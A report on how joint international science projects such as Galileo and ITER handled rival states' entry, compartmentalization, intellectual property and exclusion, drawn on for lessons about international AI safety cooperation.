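# Admitting and excluding rival states in joint science projects, and what it suggests for AI safety research

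## What joint science projects share and how they control membership

Joint science projects are research or engineering efforts that two or more states pay for and run together under a formal agreement. Many include only allies, but others include a strategic rival, meaning a state that another state treats as a military or technological competitor, even if the two also cooperate. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on ways to measure nuclear explosions while each was building bombs to use against the other, and Americans and Russians run a space station together.

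A partner in a joint science project has to learn enough to do its share of the work, and it can take that knowledge home. Governments have tried to manage this by setting terms for a rival's entry, limiting what it may see, and providing ways to end the arrangement.

### Why rivals cooperate at all

Cost is the most obvious reason states share science projects. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *America and the International Future of Science* predicts that the next generation of large facilities, such as accelerators and space-based observatories, will be too expensive for one state to fund alone, unless a facility directly serves that state's economy or security. The International Space Station is the usual example of a shared project. Mark Uhran, a former NASA official for the station, said in an interview for the thesis *Science Mega-Project Communities* that no nation alone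 can bear the cost or the risk of such projects. But governments do fund projects alone when they consider them vital to their security, so cost probably brings rivals together mainly in fields where neither has much to hide.

Some dangers cross borders, and no state can deal with them alone. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Chinese-American agreements to fight money laundering through cryptocurrency.

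Rivals also cooperate to reduce the risk of surprises. Under the Open Skies Treaty, states let each other fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over their territory, with sensors of an agreed resolution, so that they didn't have to guess what the other side's army was doing. For the same reason, China and the US agreed in September 2026 to create a channel for handling AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, argues in *U.S.-China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads* that during the early Cold War and the space race Washington kept channels open where they gave it a useful view of its rival's capabilities.

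Finally, a state may want influence over the other side or a third state. The United States and China signed a science and technology agreement in January 1979, weeks after they established diplomatic relations. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024), the United States wanted closer ties with China to counter the Soviet Union, and in the 1980s and 1990s it hoped such ties would draw China into the global system and affect its behavior. Influence is the hardest of these motives to satisfy. American policy now treats China as a strategic competitor, and some observers think China used the agreement to catch up.

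A state can act on most of these motives without a joint project. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination, in which states acknowledge shared views or pursue a common goal in parallel, from collaboration, in which they do the work jointly. When the American and Chinese presidents agreed in November 2024 that humans would keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, neither side had to show the other anything. Joint work does require this, and the first difficulty is deciding what to show.

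### What a project can share

To illustrate the differences, suppose that two rival states, Arland and Belmark, border the same tsunami-prone sea and decide to lay a line of hydrophones (underwater microphones) on the seabed to detect earthquakes. Arland makes the world's most sensitive hydrophones, and Belmark has the cable ships to lay them. The hydrophones are dual use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses, because they can detect submarines as well as distant earthquakes.

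The two states could share six different things, and each leaks technology in a different way. The Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), by a task force advising the Pentagon, ranks 17 ways technology can pass from companies to foreign buyers and focuses chiefly on Communist countries. Turnkey factories, which the seller builds and hands over ready to run, rank highest, followed by licences with extensive teaching, joint ventures, and technical exchange with ongoing contact. Trade exhibits rank last.

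Published results, such as the observatory's catalogue of earthquakes, reach members and outsiders at the same time. They contain little of the detail that a builder needs. But they can guide a country's work, as the Defense Science Board noted of public information in general, because a country that knows which approach worked can put its resources into it.

Designs are easy to copy and hard to control once copied. But although a drawing of Arland's hydrophone shows Belmark what to build, it doesn't show why the engineers chose those dimensions or which alternatives failed. Engineering documents rank seventh.

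Belmark could cut open a hydrophone, but the board's industry panels found that taking products apart rarely reveals how to design and manufacture them to the current standard. The board therefore advised judging a finished product by what the buyer could do with it. It made an exception for "keystone" equipment, the one special machine that completes a production line of otherwise ordinary tools. The finding applies to physical goods, whereas someone who copies a computer file has the working product and needs no factory.

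The board most wanted to protect manufacturing know-how, such as how to cast the hydrophone's ceramic and what to do when a batch cracks. This knowledge spreads slowly and usually needs a teacher, but the board described releasing it as irreversible, because the recipient gains a skill it can use to make further advances.

Operational control is the power to run the system, change its settings or switch it off. Giving it to a rival may do harm even if the rival learns very little. If Belmark's staff run the shore station, they can mute the microphones whenever a Belmark submarine passes. Bucknall and colleagues raise a similar worry about jointly built computing infrastructure, in which a partner could hide a backdoor.

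Access to people can transfer any of the other five. An engineer who spends years on the same ship as Arland's team can ask a question, try the answer at home and come back with a better question. This is close to how the board describes effective transfer. Exchanges of people can also be very uneven. The Congressional Research Service counted 124,350 Chinese graduate students in the United States in 2023, compared with a reported 469 American students in China.

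The board itself called the ranking arbitrary, although its four panels (on airframes, jet engines, instruments and semiconductors) agreed closely. Many panel members were executives of companies that sold high-technology products, so the advice to relax controls on product sales suited them. The panels studied industrial firms and left scientific exchanges between governments out of the ranking, but warned that such exchanges could transfer technology effectively and needed careful monitoring. Still, the central observation, that people learn more from sustained contact than from objects or documents, fits joint science projects well, since they consist largely of such contact.

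### Export controls, in-kind contributions and ownership

Export controls are national laws that restrict sending listed goods, software or know-how abroad. If Arland lists its hydrophones, each shipment to Belmark needs a licence. Sharing knowledge can also count as an export. *Deemed exports and fundamental research involving chemical and biological items*, guidance from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), explains that showing or telling a foreign national controlled technology inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, so even a workshop tour can qualify. If Arland adopted the American rules, an Arland engineer might need a licence before explaining the casting process to a Belmark colleague in Arland.

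Two features of the American rules matter for joint science. The first is an exemption for fundamental research, meaning work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which they have accepted no secrecy restrictions. The exemption covers technology and software but not physical goods, so a university whose joint project qualifies may still need permission to ship a dangerous pathogen to its foreign partner. The second is a distinction between knowing how to operate equipment and knowing how to make it. Under the BIS definition, know-how counts as controlled "use" technology only if it covers all six of operating, installing, maintaining, repairing, overhauling and refurbishing. Belmark's technicians could therefore learn to operate a hydrophone without a licence, but lessons in building one would require a licence. The Defense Science Board would have drawn the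 line in roughly the same place.

Commerce also shares control over exports with other agencies. Berkeley Lab's *Export Control Regulatory Agencies* lists the State Department for arms, the Treasury for sanctions, and the Energy Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for nuclear exports.

An in-kind contribution is a share of a project provided as finished components or staff instead of money. Belmark might cover its half of the observatory with ships, crews and several hundred kilometres of finished cable. Governments like this arrangement because the spending goes to their own companies. It also lets Belmark keep its cable-making know-how at home, since it hands over only the finished cable. However, Arland cannot repair the observatory without Belmark, and the two sides must still exchange enough information about plugs, voltages and tolerances for the parts to fit.

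Joint science projects distinguish two kinds of intellectual property. Background intellectual property is knowledge that a partner had before or outside the project, such as Arland's hydrophone design. Generated intellectual property is knowledge that the project produces, such as software that the joint team writes to tell earthquakes from passing ships. Problems arise when the project improves something that a partner already owned. Suppose the joint team finds a way to double the hydrophone's range. If Belmark has rights only to generated knowledge, it co-owns an improvement to a device that it isn't allowed to build. If it also gets rights to the background knowledge, Arland has to share its hydrophone design. ITER, the fusion project, has detailed licensing rules for this problem.

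The US-China agreement has led to disputes over who benefits from joint research. In 2017 American patent officials identified more than 400 Chinese patents tied to its projects that China had commercialized without commercial benefit to the United States. The Congressional Research Service also reports that officials on both sides praised a ten-year joint centre on clean energy, while a number of American firms complained that its focus on commercial technology ignored concerns about sharing foundational American know-how. The patent count doesn't establish how much, if anything, the United States lost, because it doesn't include the patents' values. Some of the patents may also rest on results that anyone could have used, since the agreement called for partners to make project information public unless they agreed otherwise.

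### Entry terms, compartmentalization and expulsion

Entry terms are the conditions a state must accept to join a project, including contributions in money or in kind, rules on intellectual property, and limits on subject matter. When the United States and China renewed their science agreement in December 2024, the United States insisted on a narrower scope. The new text covers only basic research and excludes critical and emerging technologies, according to the State Department in ABC News' *US updates a science and technology pact with China*.

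Entry terms that depend on promises are hard to enforce. The Defense Science Board advised against relying on a buyer's statement of intended use to control design and manufacturing know-how, because nobody can monitor how a trained engineer uses an idea. Promises to share are no easier to enforce. According to the Congressional Research Service, China reportedly withheld influenza strains that American vaccine makers needed, and in 2019 it cut off access to US-funded coronavirus work in Wuhan.

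Compartmentalization means dividing a project so that a partner can work on one part without seeing another. Arland could deliver its hydrophones as sealed units, let Belmark lay the cable, and send both countries data filtered to remove the frequencies that reveal submarines. In a real case from the early 1960s, the United States decided to share with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. Bucknall and colleagues attribute this partly to the simplicity of the early locks, which American officials could explain without revealing anything about the warhead. The method becomes less practical when the sensitive and harmless parts are harder to separate. Engineers cannot fix faults in parts they are not allowed to see, and a rival has good reason to distrust sealed equipment that the other side built.

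Expulsion means ending a partner's participation against its will, including by letting an agreement lapse. A fixed term makes this easy, because a government can remove a partner by declining to sign a renewal. The US-China agreement lapsed on August 27, 2024, after two six-month extensions, although neither government had expelled the other. They revived it on December 13 for five years. According to VOA, the American state-funded broadcaster, the renewed agreement has a clause that permits cancelling proposed projects in the case of "bad faith action".

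These instruments differ more in timing than in severity. Arland can expel Belmark, reclaim the hydrophones and take over the shore station. That would stop Belmark's engineers from learning more from the project, but Arland cannot take back what they have already learned. A state that wants to keep knowledge from a rival needs to protect it earlier, through entry terms or compartmentalization.

### Why AI safety researchers look to these projects

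AI safety research aims to prevent harm from AI systems by, among other things, testing them, understanding them and checking claims about them. A harmful system built in one country can do damage in another, and the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, are strategic rivals. Researchers therefore look for cases where rivals worked together on something dangerous. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) uses the American-Soviet precedent to argue that adversaries can develop verification tools together while competing over the technology itself, since every side gains from a common standard. Other researchers have drawn on the examples of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the civil aviation authority and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva.

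Some critics question how well these precedents apply to AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature survey, finds that most analyses of an "IAEA for AI" also stress how deeply the nuclear and AI fields differ. The Royal Society's *Science diplomacy in an era of disruption* (2025), written with the American Association for the Advancement of Science, doubts that Cold War precedents help much during the present wars in Ukraine, the Middle East and Sudan, and notes that the renewed US-China agreement leaves out AI and semiconductors. Joint safety work could also teach a rival to build stronger AI systems, a risk that an earthquake observatory does not pose.

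Projects among allies reveal little about admitting a competitor. Five cases are more informative because in each a rival took part or was refused: Galileo, the European satellite navigation system; ITER, a fusion reactor under construction in France; the International Space Station; CERN; and American-Soviet work on nuclear verification (checking that a state keeps to an arms agreement). The sample is favourable because it includes only projects that got far enough to have members, budgets or instruments, and leaves out those that rivals discussed but never began.

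## Galileo: China as a paying partner without access to the secure signal

Galileo is the European Union's satellite navigation system, a counterpart to the American GPS and the Russian GLONASS. Its satellites broadcast the time and their own positions. A receiver uses each signal's travel time to work out its distance from the satellite, and it needs at least four satellites to fix its position. A timing error of a billionth of a second puts the distance off by about 30 centimetres, so the satellites carry atomic clocks. The technology has both civilian and military uses, such as finding an address and guiding missiles.

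China agreed to join Galileo in 2003 and promised about €200 million. Within four years it had lost its seat, and it later completed its own global system, BeiDou.

### The signal that Europe kept back

The European Commission first proposed a European navigation programme in 1994. The plan for Galileo was 30 satellites orbiting at about 23,000 kilometres. According to the European Court of Auditors' *The Management of the Galileo Programme's Development and Validation Phase* (2009), Europe wanted Galileo partly to declare that it could navigate independently. The US Department of Defense developed and runs GPS, and the US government openly warns that it will jam the signal to prevent hostile use.

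The auditors describe five Galileo services. The open service is free to everyone. The safety-of-life service adds a warning when accuracy drops, mainly for aircraft and ships. The commercial service gives access to two extra encrypted signals. The search and rescue service picks up distress beacons. The fifth, the Public Regulated Service (PRS), is an encrypted signal with controlled access for emergency services, security forces and the military.

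The PRS mattered because it was meant to keep working when other signals didn't. In a war, a government might jam the open signals over a battlefield to deny them to its enemy, while its own troops navigated by the encrypted PRS. An enemy with PRS receivers could also navigate, and one that knew the signal's design in detail could more easily jam or fake it. Planners also expected about a third of Galileo's potential revenue to come from PRS users. EU members disagreed about military use, and the European Court of Auditors names that disagreement as one cause of a 15-month delay in approving Galileo's development.

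### What the 2003 agreement opened and what it withheld

Europe had several reasons to want China in Galileo. The project was running years behind schedule. The United States had effectively banned exports of satellite technology to China from 1999, so European contractors saw a large market without American competitors. Brussels also welcomed Chinese support because Washington opposed a rival to GPS. David Lague's 2013 Reuters investigation, included in his *Breakout* (2014), found that the EU saw little risk in the partnership because it considered China's space industry backward and did not regard the Chinese army as a threat to Europe.

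Security was nevertheless on the agenda from the start. In December 2002 EU ministers invited the Commission to propose negotiating instructions that took account of security, according to Times Higher Education's *Proposed Council Decision on the Cooperation Agreement* (2003). Talks opened in March 2003, negotiators had a draft by September 18, and the two sides planned to sign at a summit on October 30. The Commission's vice-president for transport, Loyola de Palacio, put the expected Chinese stake at about €200 million, according to Times Higher Education's *GALILEO* (2003).

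The Council of the European Union's *Cooperation Agreement on a Civil Global Navigation Satellite System (GNSS)* (2003) opened these sectors to cooperation under Article 4(1): scientific research, industrial manufacturing, training, applications, service and market development, trade, radio spectrum, standards and certification, security, and "integrity" (warnings to users when a signal becomes unreliable). A joint advisory group would guide cooperation on satellite manufacturing, launches and ground stations, so China could expect to help build the system as well as use it.

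Article 4(2) required "an appropriate separate agreement" for the PRS (the secure signal), the system's security features, the critical control features of its global segment, and exchanges of classified information. The agreement's definition of Galileo mentions only open, commercial and safety-of-life services, so the PRS appears in the text only as something withheld. Compartmentalizing the project in the entry terms let the two sides sign within months, because they did not have to settle whether China would ever get the secure signal.

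The two sides appear never to have made the separate agreement. In June 2006 SpaceNews reported that China was one of several non-European countries that had asked to use the PRS, and that the signal would not be open to governments outside Europe. Some European officials suspected China of using a threat over radio frequencies to get access, which would make little sense if China already had access.

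Two less prominent provisions proved at least as important. Article 4(3) preserved national export controls on dual-use goods and know-how, so joining Galileo gave China no right to European technology that a government refused to license. The same paragraph said the agreement would not affect the rules of the Galileo Joint Undertaking, which then managed the programme, or those of any successor. China had a place in the Joint Undertaking but no promise of one in its successor.

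### How China lost its seat

The Joint Undertaking's founding members were the Commission and the European Space Agency (ESA), a separate organisation with its own member states. China's National Remote Sensing Centre joined in October 2004, and several Chinese nationals worked at the Joint Undertaking's Brussels offices. The Joint Undertaking was temporary, and the Commission had proposed a successor, the Supervisory Authority, in July 2003, three months before the summit with China. The EU created the Supervisory Authority in July 2004, three months before China joined the Joint Undertaking.

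The Supervisory Authority would own Galileo and have at least some oversight of the PRS. On June 9, 2006, EU transport ministers began to debate China's role, and officials told SpaceNews that a consensus was forming to keep China out of the Authority. One said that Europe wanted a relationship with the Chinese "but we cannot let them join the Supervisory Authority". The Joint Undertaking closed at the end of that year, and the Authority took over its work.

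The EU had planned for a private consortium to build and run Galileo under a concession, with investors covering at least two thirds of the deployment cost. Talks with the consortium stalled in early 2007, and later that year ministers decided to pay for everything from the EU budget. With full public funding, the project no longer needed China's €200 million and could restrict who won its contracts. Lague reports that by 2010 Galileo had come under new rules on security, technology and procurement, and the partnership had effectively dissolved. EU officials assured American diplomats that no Chinese technical staff would work on the project.

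Europe did all this without formally expelling China. The 2003 agreement ran for five years and renewed automatically unless one side gave three months' notice. Europe didn't need to give notice, because the agreement gave China no right to a seat in the new body or to future contracts. Inside GNSS's *Brussels View* reports that a representative of China's main space contractor later said of the experience, at a conference in Brussels, "we were invited, and then we were uninvited".

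Some of these changes had causes unrelated to China. The Joint Undertaking was designed to be temporary, and the private concession failed for reasons including unrealistic preparation and quarrels among member states over which of their companies would benefit. The reorganisation also hurt partners whom nobody was trying to remove. The European Court of Auditors found that closing the Joint Undertaking damaged relations with its Israeli member as well as its Chinese one, because of problems in transferring their agreements to the new Authority. Talks with Brazil, Mexico, Chile, Canada, Argentina and Australia stopped too. But ministers did consider full Chinese membership of the new body and leaned against it, and the reorganisation let them act on their security worries without terminating anything.

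### What China actually paid

China paid only a fraction of the €200 million cited in most accounts of the affair. The European Court of Auditors splits the contribution into €5 million for the Joint Undertaking's base capital and money for China's own industry to do Galileo work. China did not provide all of the money for its industry.

FlightGlobal reported that China planned to spend €70 million in the first phase, including the €5 million entrance fee. Lague traced 12 contracts, which were to account for €33 million. The first three date from July 2005, according to Times Higher Education's *Concrete Involvement of Chinese industries in the Galileo Programme* (2005). If China paid for all 12 in full, it spent about €38 million including the entrance fee, less than a fifth of what it had promised.

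Even this overstates what Europe received. European industry experts told Lague that Chinese contractors spent virtually all the budgeted money in China and kept the resulting hardware and intellectual property. Zhang Kefei, a navigation researcher in Melbourne, complained that Europe treated China as "a funds provider rather than an equal collaborator". The complaint about unequal treatment has some force, given Article 4(2) and the Supervisory Authority, but the sums don't suggest that Europe got much funding from China.

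### What China learned

The contracts covered signal interference in the ionosphere (the electrically charged upper atmosphere, which delays the signals), measuring satellite positions with lasers, predicting orbits, testing ground receivers, and search and rescue. None of this work was part of the PRS, but a country building its own navigation system needs most of it. State aerospace firms, including a major missile designer, owned China Galileo Industries, the company China set up to run the work.

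Contact with European companies and institutes may have mattered more for technology transfer than the contracts themselves. In a 2009 cable from the American embassy in Brussels, later published by Wikileaks, a senior EU official described how staff from China's science ministry made "shopping" visits to companies and institutes across Europe, presenting the signed contracts as authority for technology transfers. According to the same cable, some European components, which it did not identify, reached China against the Commission's wishes. This fits the Defense Science Board's ranking, which put technical exchange with ongoing contact near the top. But the evidence is thin. It comes from officials on one side, speaking privately to an American government that had urged Europe to withhold technology, and Lague concluded that it is unclear how much know-how changed hands. Some Chinese researchers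 maintain that Europe held back the key technologies and that this helped end the partnership.

The best-documented transfer is a sale of atomic clocks. After failing to buy clocks from EADS, the European aerospace group, China ordered 18 to 20 rubidium clocks from Temex, a Swiss firm that also supplied Galileo. Temex's chief executive, Pascal Rochet, discussed the order openly with SpaceNews in June 2006, after the Swiss authorities had approved the export. He said the clocks were about three times less accurate than the rubidium clocks Temex was building for Galileo. Articles in Chinese technical journals suggest that the clocks went into BeiDou satellites.

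Temex also built a more accurate clock for Galileo, the passive hydrogen maser, but could not sell it to China because ESA owned the technology. Temex had developed the maser under an ESA contract, and ESA had to approve any export. The rubidium clock needed only a Swiss licence because Temex had designed it itself, which made it the firm's background intellectual property. Galileo's rules protected the technology Galileo had paid for but did not cover a supplier's older products, and Article 4(2) did not apply to a private sale in a country outside the EU.

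It is harder to judge how much the clocks helped. Rochet estimated that about 80 Chinese scientists had already worked on atomic clocks for five or six years and would match his firm's rubidium clocks within another three or four years. A Chinese state institute began developing rubidium clocks in 2004 and later built ten for BeiDou. Lague leaves open whether Chinese firms mastered the technology or copied the Swiss design. If Rochet was right, the purchase gave China, which was in a hurry to launch, working clocks some years before it could make equally good ones.

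### The dispute over frequencies

In the weeks before the June 2006 meeting, Chinese officials told their European counterparts that they would expand BeiDou, which then had three satellites, into a global system called Compass. They said they might place its encrypted military signal on the frequencies that Europe had chosen for the PRS and the United States had chosen for its future military signal.

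A Chinese military signal on the same frequency as the PRS, which engineers call an overlay, would undo much of the point of the PRS. If Europe wanted to deny China the use of its signal in some region, European forces would have to jam that frequency, which would jam the PRS as well. China would face the same problem in reverse, but it would have gained a veto. The Space Review argued in a commentary that the PRS would become almost useless for military purposes unless China gave permission.

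Europe was in a weak position to object because it had itself proposed, a few years earlier, to overlay a Galileo signal on American ones, a parallel that eoPortal draws. The United States had pressed Europe to move the signal, and the two settled their differences by agreement in 2004. But Europe could not persuade China to change its plans at an international meeting in California in December 2008, and Inside GNSS later reported that years of negotiation had made little progress. In their 2003 agreement, Europe and China had promised to exchange information on their frequency filings and to promote adequate frequencies for both Galileo and BeiDou, but the agreement provided only for "friendly consultations" if they disagreed.

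Brian Weeden, a former US Air Force officer, saw the overlay as a calculated response to the failed Galileo deal. But China raised the idea while it still belonged to the Joint Undertaking, so the officials who suspected a bargaining move to obtain the PRS may have been closer to the truth. Neither account is based on Chinese documents. Rainer Grohe, who ran the Joint Undertaking, said the Chinese had described Compass to him as "more of a political issue than a commercial one".

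A Commission official, Hartwig Bischoff, acknowledged that Chinese participation in EU research fell across the board after the Galileo partnership failed, although he thought it was recovering. That decline may have been a larger loss for Europe than the roughly €160 million left unpaid.

### Did exclusion cause BeiDou?

The dates count against a strong version of the common claim that Europe shut China out of Galileo and China built a rival in response. Dinerman comes close to this claim in *Galileo gets a Chinese overlay*, arguing that China had no good reason to accept a minor role once Europe had refused it full membership.

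| Year | Galileo and China's place in it | BeiDou |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | | China officially starts the programme |
| 2000 | Commission presents its plan for the system | China launches two experimental satellites |
| 2003 | EU and China sign the cooperation agreement | China begins buying Swiss atomic clocks by 2007 at the latest, possibly this year |
| 2004 | China joins the Joint Undertaking | A state institute starts work on rubidium clocks |
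| 2006 | Ministers lean towards barring China; the Joint Undertaking closes | China tells Europe about its global system |
| 2007 | The private concession fails | In April, China launches the first satellite of its new constellation |
| 2010 | The partnership has effectively ended | Launches continue |
| 2018 | | Service extends to Europe and Africa |

BeiDou was ten years old when China signed the agreement, and the preamble acknowledges the "advanced state" of China's work on it. The Swiss clock order is also evidence of earlier planning. From what Temex's customers told the firm about radiation, Rochet inferred a constellation of 21 satellites in medium orbit, which GPS and Galileo also use. Engineers could not have specified such a system in the days after a ministers' meeting, so China was planning it while it was still a partner.

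In 2003 BeiDou was a small regional system, and Europe had already declined to promise China the PRS, Galileo's secure signal. China would probably have expanded BeiDou even with access to that signal, because European authorities would still have controlled it and Chinese planners had seen how effectively American forces used GPS in the 1991 Gulf War. Li Yuanzheng, a member of China's legislature, told a conference in 2006 that the country needed both its own system and a role in Galileo. Europeans built Galileo for similar reasons, even though they were allies of the United States and could use GPS for free. *E.U.-China Partnership on the Galileo Satellite System* points out that Russia, which Europe had not excluded, decided at about the same time to complete GLONASS.

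Exclusion probably removed a reason for China to go slowly or to compromise over frequencies, and it may have affected how fast China launched. By December 2013 China had 16 satellites in orbit, while Galileo, due to open in 2008, had yet to start service. Fortune's *China's GPS Rival Extends Its Reach to Europe and Africa* (2018) reported that China's system had expanded beyond Asia, and China launched the last satellite of its global constellation in June 2020. Nobody knows how much later China would have completed the constellation if it had stayed in Galileo, and it might have done so sooner because of what its engineers could have learned there. The same uncertainty applies to the space station China built after the United States kept it out of the international one.

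### Britain, an ally that became an outsider

The United Kingdom helped develop Galileo as an EU member, and its companies held contracts in the programme, which was worth about €10 billion. After Britain voted to leave the EU, the Commission began to treat it as a future foreign state. According to Armstrong's *Britain risks being excluded from EU's Galileo navigation system*, by 2018 the Commission was already leaving Britain out of some security discussions, and reports suggested that it would block British work on the PRS. Britain's defence secretary, Gavin Williamson, urged the Commission not to play politics. Its spokesman replied that this was the time to adjust cooperation to the way the EU deals with other countries outside the bloc.

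The EU did not see Britain as a strategic rival, so the British case helps to distinguish the effects of suspicion from those of procedure. The EU's PRS rules, adopted in 2011 when Britain was a member, make access depend on membership. A non-member can gain access only by concluding two agreements with the EU, one on protecting classified information and one on the terms of PRS use. An access agreement may let the country's firms make PRS receivers, but not the security modules inside them. Like Article 4(2), the rules withhold access until a separate agreement grants it. In 2018 the United States and Norway were seeking access by this route, and Peter de Selding, editor of the trade publication Space Intel Report, expected them to get it and Britain to follow eventually.

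In late 2018 the British government announced that it would not use Galileo for defence or critical infrastructure and would explore a system of its own. It dropped the plan for its own system in 2020, and Britain had no agreement on the PRS when its transition out of the EU ended that December.

Excluding Britain protected less than excluding China had, because Article 4(2) had kept China away from the PRS from the start, whereas British officials and engineers had years of inside knowledge that the EU could not take back. After Europe shut them out, Britain gave up on its own navigation system and China finished one. Britain could rely on the encrypted military signal of GPS, which the United States shares with its allies. China had no such ally, and it had started building its system long before anyone excluded it.

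## ITER: rivals as equal members of a fusion project

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction at Cadarache in southern France. Fusion releases energy by merging light atomic nuclei, as the sun does. ITER will use deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, as fuel, according to the European Commission's *Fusion energy and ITER*. The machine is a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped chamber surrounded by magnets that keep the hot fuel away from the walls. ITER's members want to show that fusion can give off far more heat than it takes to heat the fuel, but the reactor will not supply electricity.

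ITER's members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. China and Russia are the United States' two main strategic rivals, and Indian and Chinese soldiers have fought on their shared border. China joined Galileo as a partner whose access Europe had limited in advance, but in ITER it is a founding member with the same legal rights as the United States, and the treaty gives the other members no way to expel it.

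### How the seven members came together

ITER goes back to a 1985 summit between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, according to Seed Daily. The United States, Russia (at first the Soviet Union), Japan and Euratom, the nuclear energy community through which EU states take part, then designed a reactor together. In the late 1990s the US Congress objected to the cost and stopped paying the American share. The other three finished a smaller, cheaper design.

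Canada, Euratom, Japan and Russia began talks on building ITER in November 2001. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2006), the United States returned and China joined in February 2003. South Korea joined that June, Canada left that December, and India joined in 2005.

China entered ITER and Galileo in the same year, but on much better terms in ITER. It joined the ITER talks more than three years before the members signed a treaty, so it helped write the rules. In Galileo, it joined a temporary body that Europe was already planning to replace.

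The worst quarrel in the negotiations was between allies. Europe wanted the reactor at Cadarache and Japan wanted it at Rokkasho, and the dispute lasted from late 2003 until a ministerial meeting in Moscow in June 2005. In return for the site, Europe gave Japanese suppliers work worth about 10% of the construction cost, promised to back a Japanese director-general, accepted more Japanese staff than Japan's share would justify, and agreed that each side would put €339 million into joint fusion work in Japan.

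Euratom pays five elevenths of the construction cost (about 45%), and the other six members pay one eleventh each (about 9%). If all seven members agree, they can add a reserve worth a tenth of the original estimate, split the same way. During operation, Euratom's share will fall to 34%, while Japan and the United States will pay 13% each and the other four members 10% each.

Votes on the ITER Council, where all members sit, are weighted roughly by financial contribution. During construction Euratom has three votes and every other member has one, and an ordinary decision needs six of the nine. Russia can be outvoted on such decisions, and so can Euratom if the other six members all oppose it. But setting the total budget, choosing the director-general, changing the cost shares and admitting a new member all require unanimity, so any member can veto them. The Council therefore needed Russia's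 agreement to appoint Pietro Barabaschi as director-general in September 2022, seven months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

### Building a reactor from parts made at home

The members provide more than 80% of the construction resources in kind, mostly as components, with some staff on loan. They split the machine into about 90 packages, each with a detailed specification, and shared them out. Each member has a Domestic Agency, which hires companies at home and delivers what they make. Russia's is part of Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation. The ITER Organization, the international body at Cadarache, is responsible for the overall design and assembles the components. It also stations field teams in the members' territories to check quality.

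The members share the work on some systems. Europe and South Korea both make sectors of the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that holds the fuel, and Europe sent its last one in autumn 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026). Six members made superconducting cable for the largest set of magnets. Under the original allocation, Russia and Japan were each to supply eight gyrotrons (tubes that heat the fuel with microwaves), Europe six and India two.

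ITER split the manufacture of its gyrotrons among members, although ordering them all from one factory would have been cheaper. Every member wanted to be able to build its own reactor later, and a country that makes some of the gyrotrons learns how to make them. The Commission acknowledged in its proposal that this allocation would make the ITER Organization and its members highly dependent on one another.

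In-kind procurement, in which members supply parts instead of money, also limits how much know-how they have to share. An American company can ship a part without teaching Russian engineers how to make it. However, the design of the whole machine is open to all members, and staff from rival states assemble it side by side.

### A treaty without an expulsion clause

The seven members signed the ITER Agreement in Paris on 21 November 2006, and it took effect in October 2007. Its text accompanies the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006).

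Article 23 allows any state or international organization to join if the Council agrees unanimously, so a single member can keep a newcomer out. Britain, a close ally of most members, lost its place in 2020 as a side effect of Brexit, because leaving Euratom also meant leaving ITER. Russia remained a member, while British companies could no longer bid for ITER contracts. In 2023 the British government considered some form of associate status, which would have needed the consent of every member, including Russia, according to Science|Business' *UK mulls associate membership of ITER fusion project after ditching full participation* (2023).

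Under Article 26, any member except the host, Euratom, may withdraw once the treaty has been in force for ten years, so the others have been free to leave since October 2017. A member that leaves still owes its full contribution to construction. If it leaves during operation, it also owes its share of the cost of dismantling the reactor. A government that withdrew today, during construction, would save only its share of the later running and dismantling costs, and it would lose its vote.

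Article 20 requires members to use what they receive or develop through ITER "solely for peaceful purposes" and bars them from passing it to others for weapons. They may still do as they like with technology they developed independently. The article provides for consultation but not inspections, so it is the kind of promise that the Defense Science Board thought unenforceable. Paragraph 5 protects members better by stating that nothing in the treaty obliges a member to transfer material, equipment or technology against its own export controls. Galileo's agreement with China had a similar clause.

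The treaty has no provision for expelling a member or suspending its vote. The members can end it early only if all of them agree (Article 24), and every party must ratify an amendment (Article 28). Adding an expulsion clause would therefore require the consent of the state it was aimed at. Under general treaty law, the other parties can end a treaty with a state that commits a material breach if they agree unanimously. But Russia has kept delivering its parts, and China and India would have to agree.

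### What members must share

The treaty's annex on intellectual property has separate rules for generated and background knowledge. A member that generates knowledge must give the other members and the ITER Organization a free, irrevocable licence to use it in publicly funded fusion research (Annex 4.1.2). For commercial fusion, it must offer a licence on terms at least as good as those it gives anyone else.

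Background knowledge still belongs to whoever already owned it. If a member builds a patented invention into an ITER component, and ITER needs that invention to run or repair the reactor, the other members get a free licence to use it in public research (4.2.2). Trade secrets are an exception. The ITER Organization may use a secret for free to build, operate and repair the reactor, but must keep it confidential (4.2.3). Other members have to pay, and the owner need only use its "best efforts" to sell them a licence or the finished item (4.2.4).

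| Knowledge in a component | ITER Organization | Other members, public fusion research | Other members, commercial fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated during the project | Free licence | Free licence | Paid licence on terms as good as anyone's |
| Background, such as an older patent | Free licence | Free licence if ITER needs the knowledge | Owner must try to supply the part or a licence |
| Background trade secret | Free licence for ITER only | Owner must try to sell the part or a licence | Owner must try to supply the part or a licence |

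The trade-secret exception covers only background knowledge, so a secret method that a company invents while making an ITER part falls under the free licence. But the annex counts know-how as intellectual property only if it has been documented, so the rules don't cover a welder's unwritten skill, although the Defense Science Board thought that kind of knowledge was the most valuable.

Greg De Temmerman, a former ITER scientist, told Science|Business that full members get all of ITER's intellectual property by default, while associates negotiate for it project by project. His account is nearly right for knowledge generated by the project but wrong for older trade secrets.

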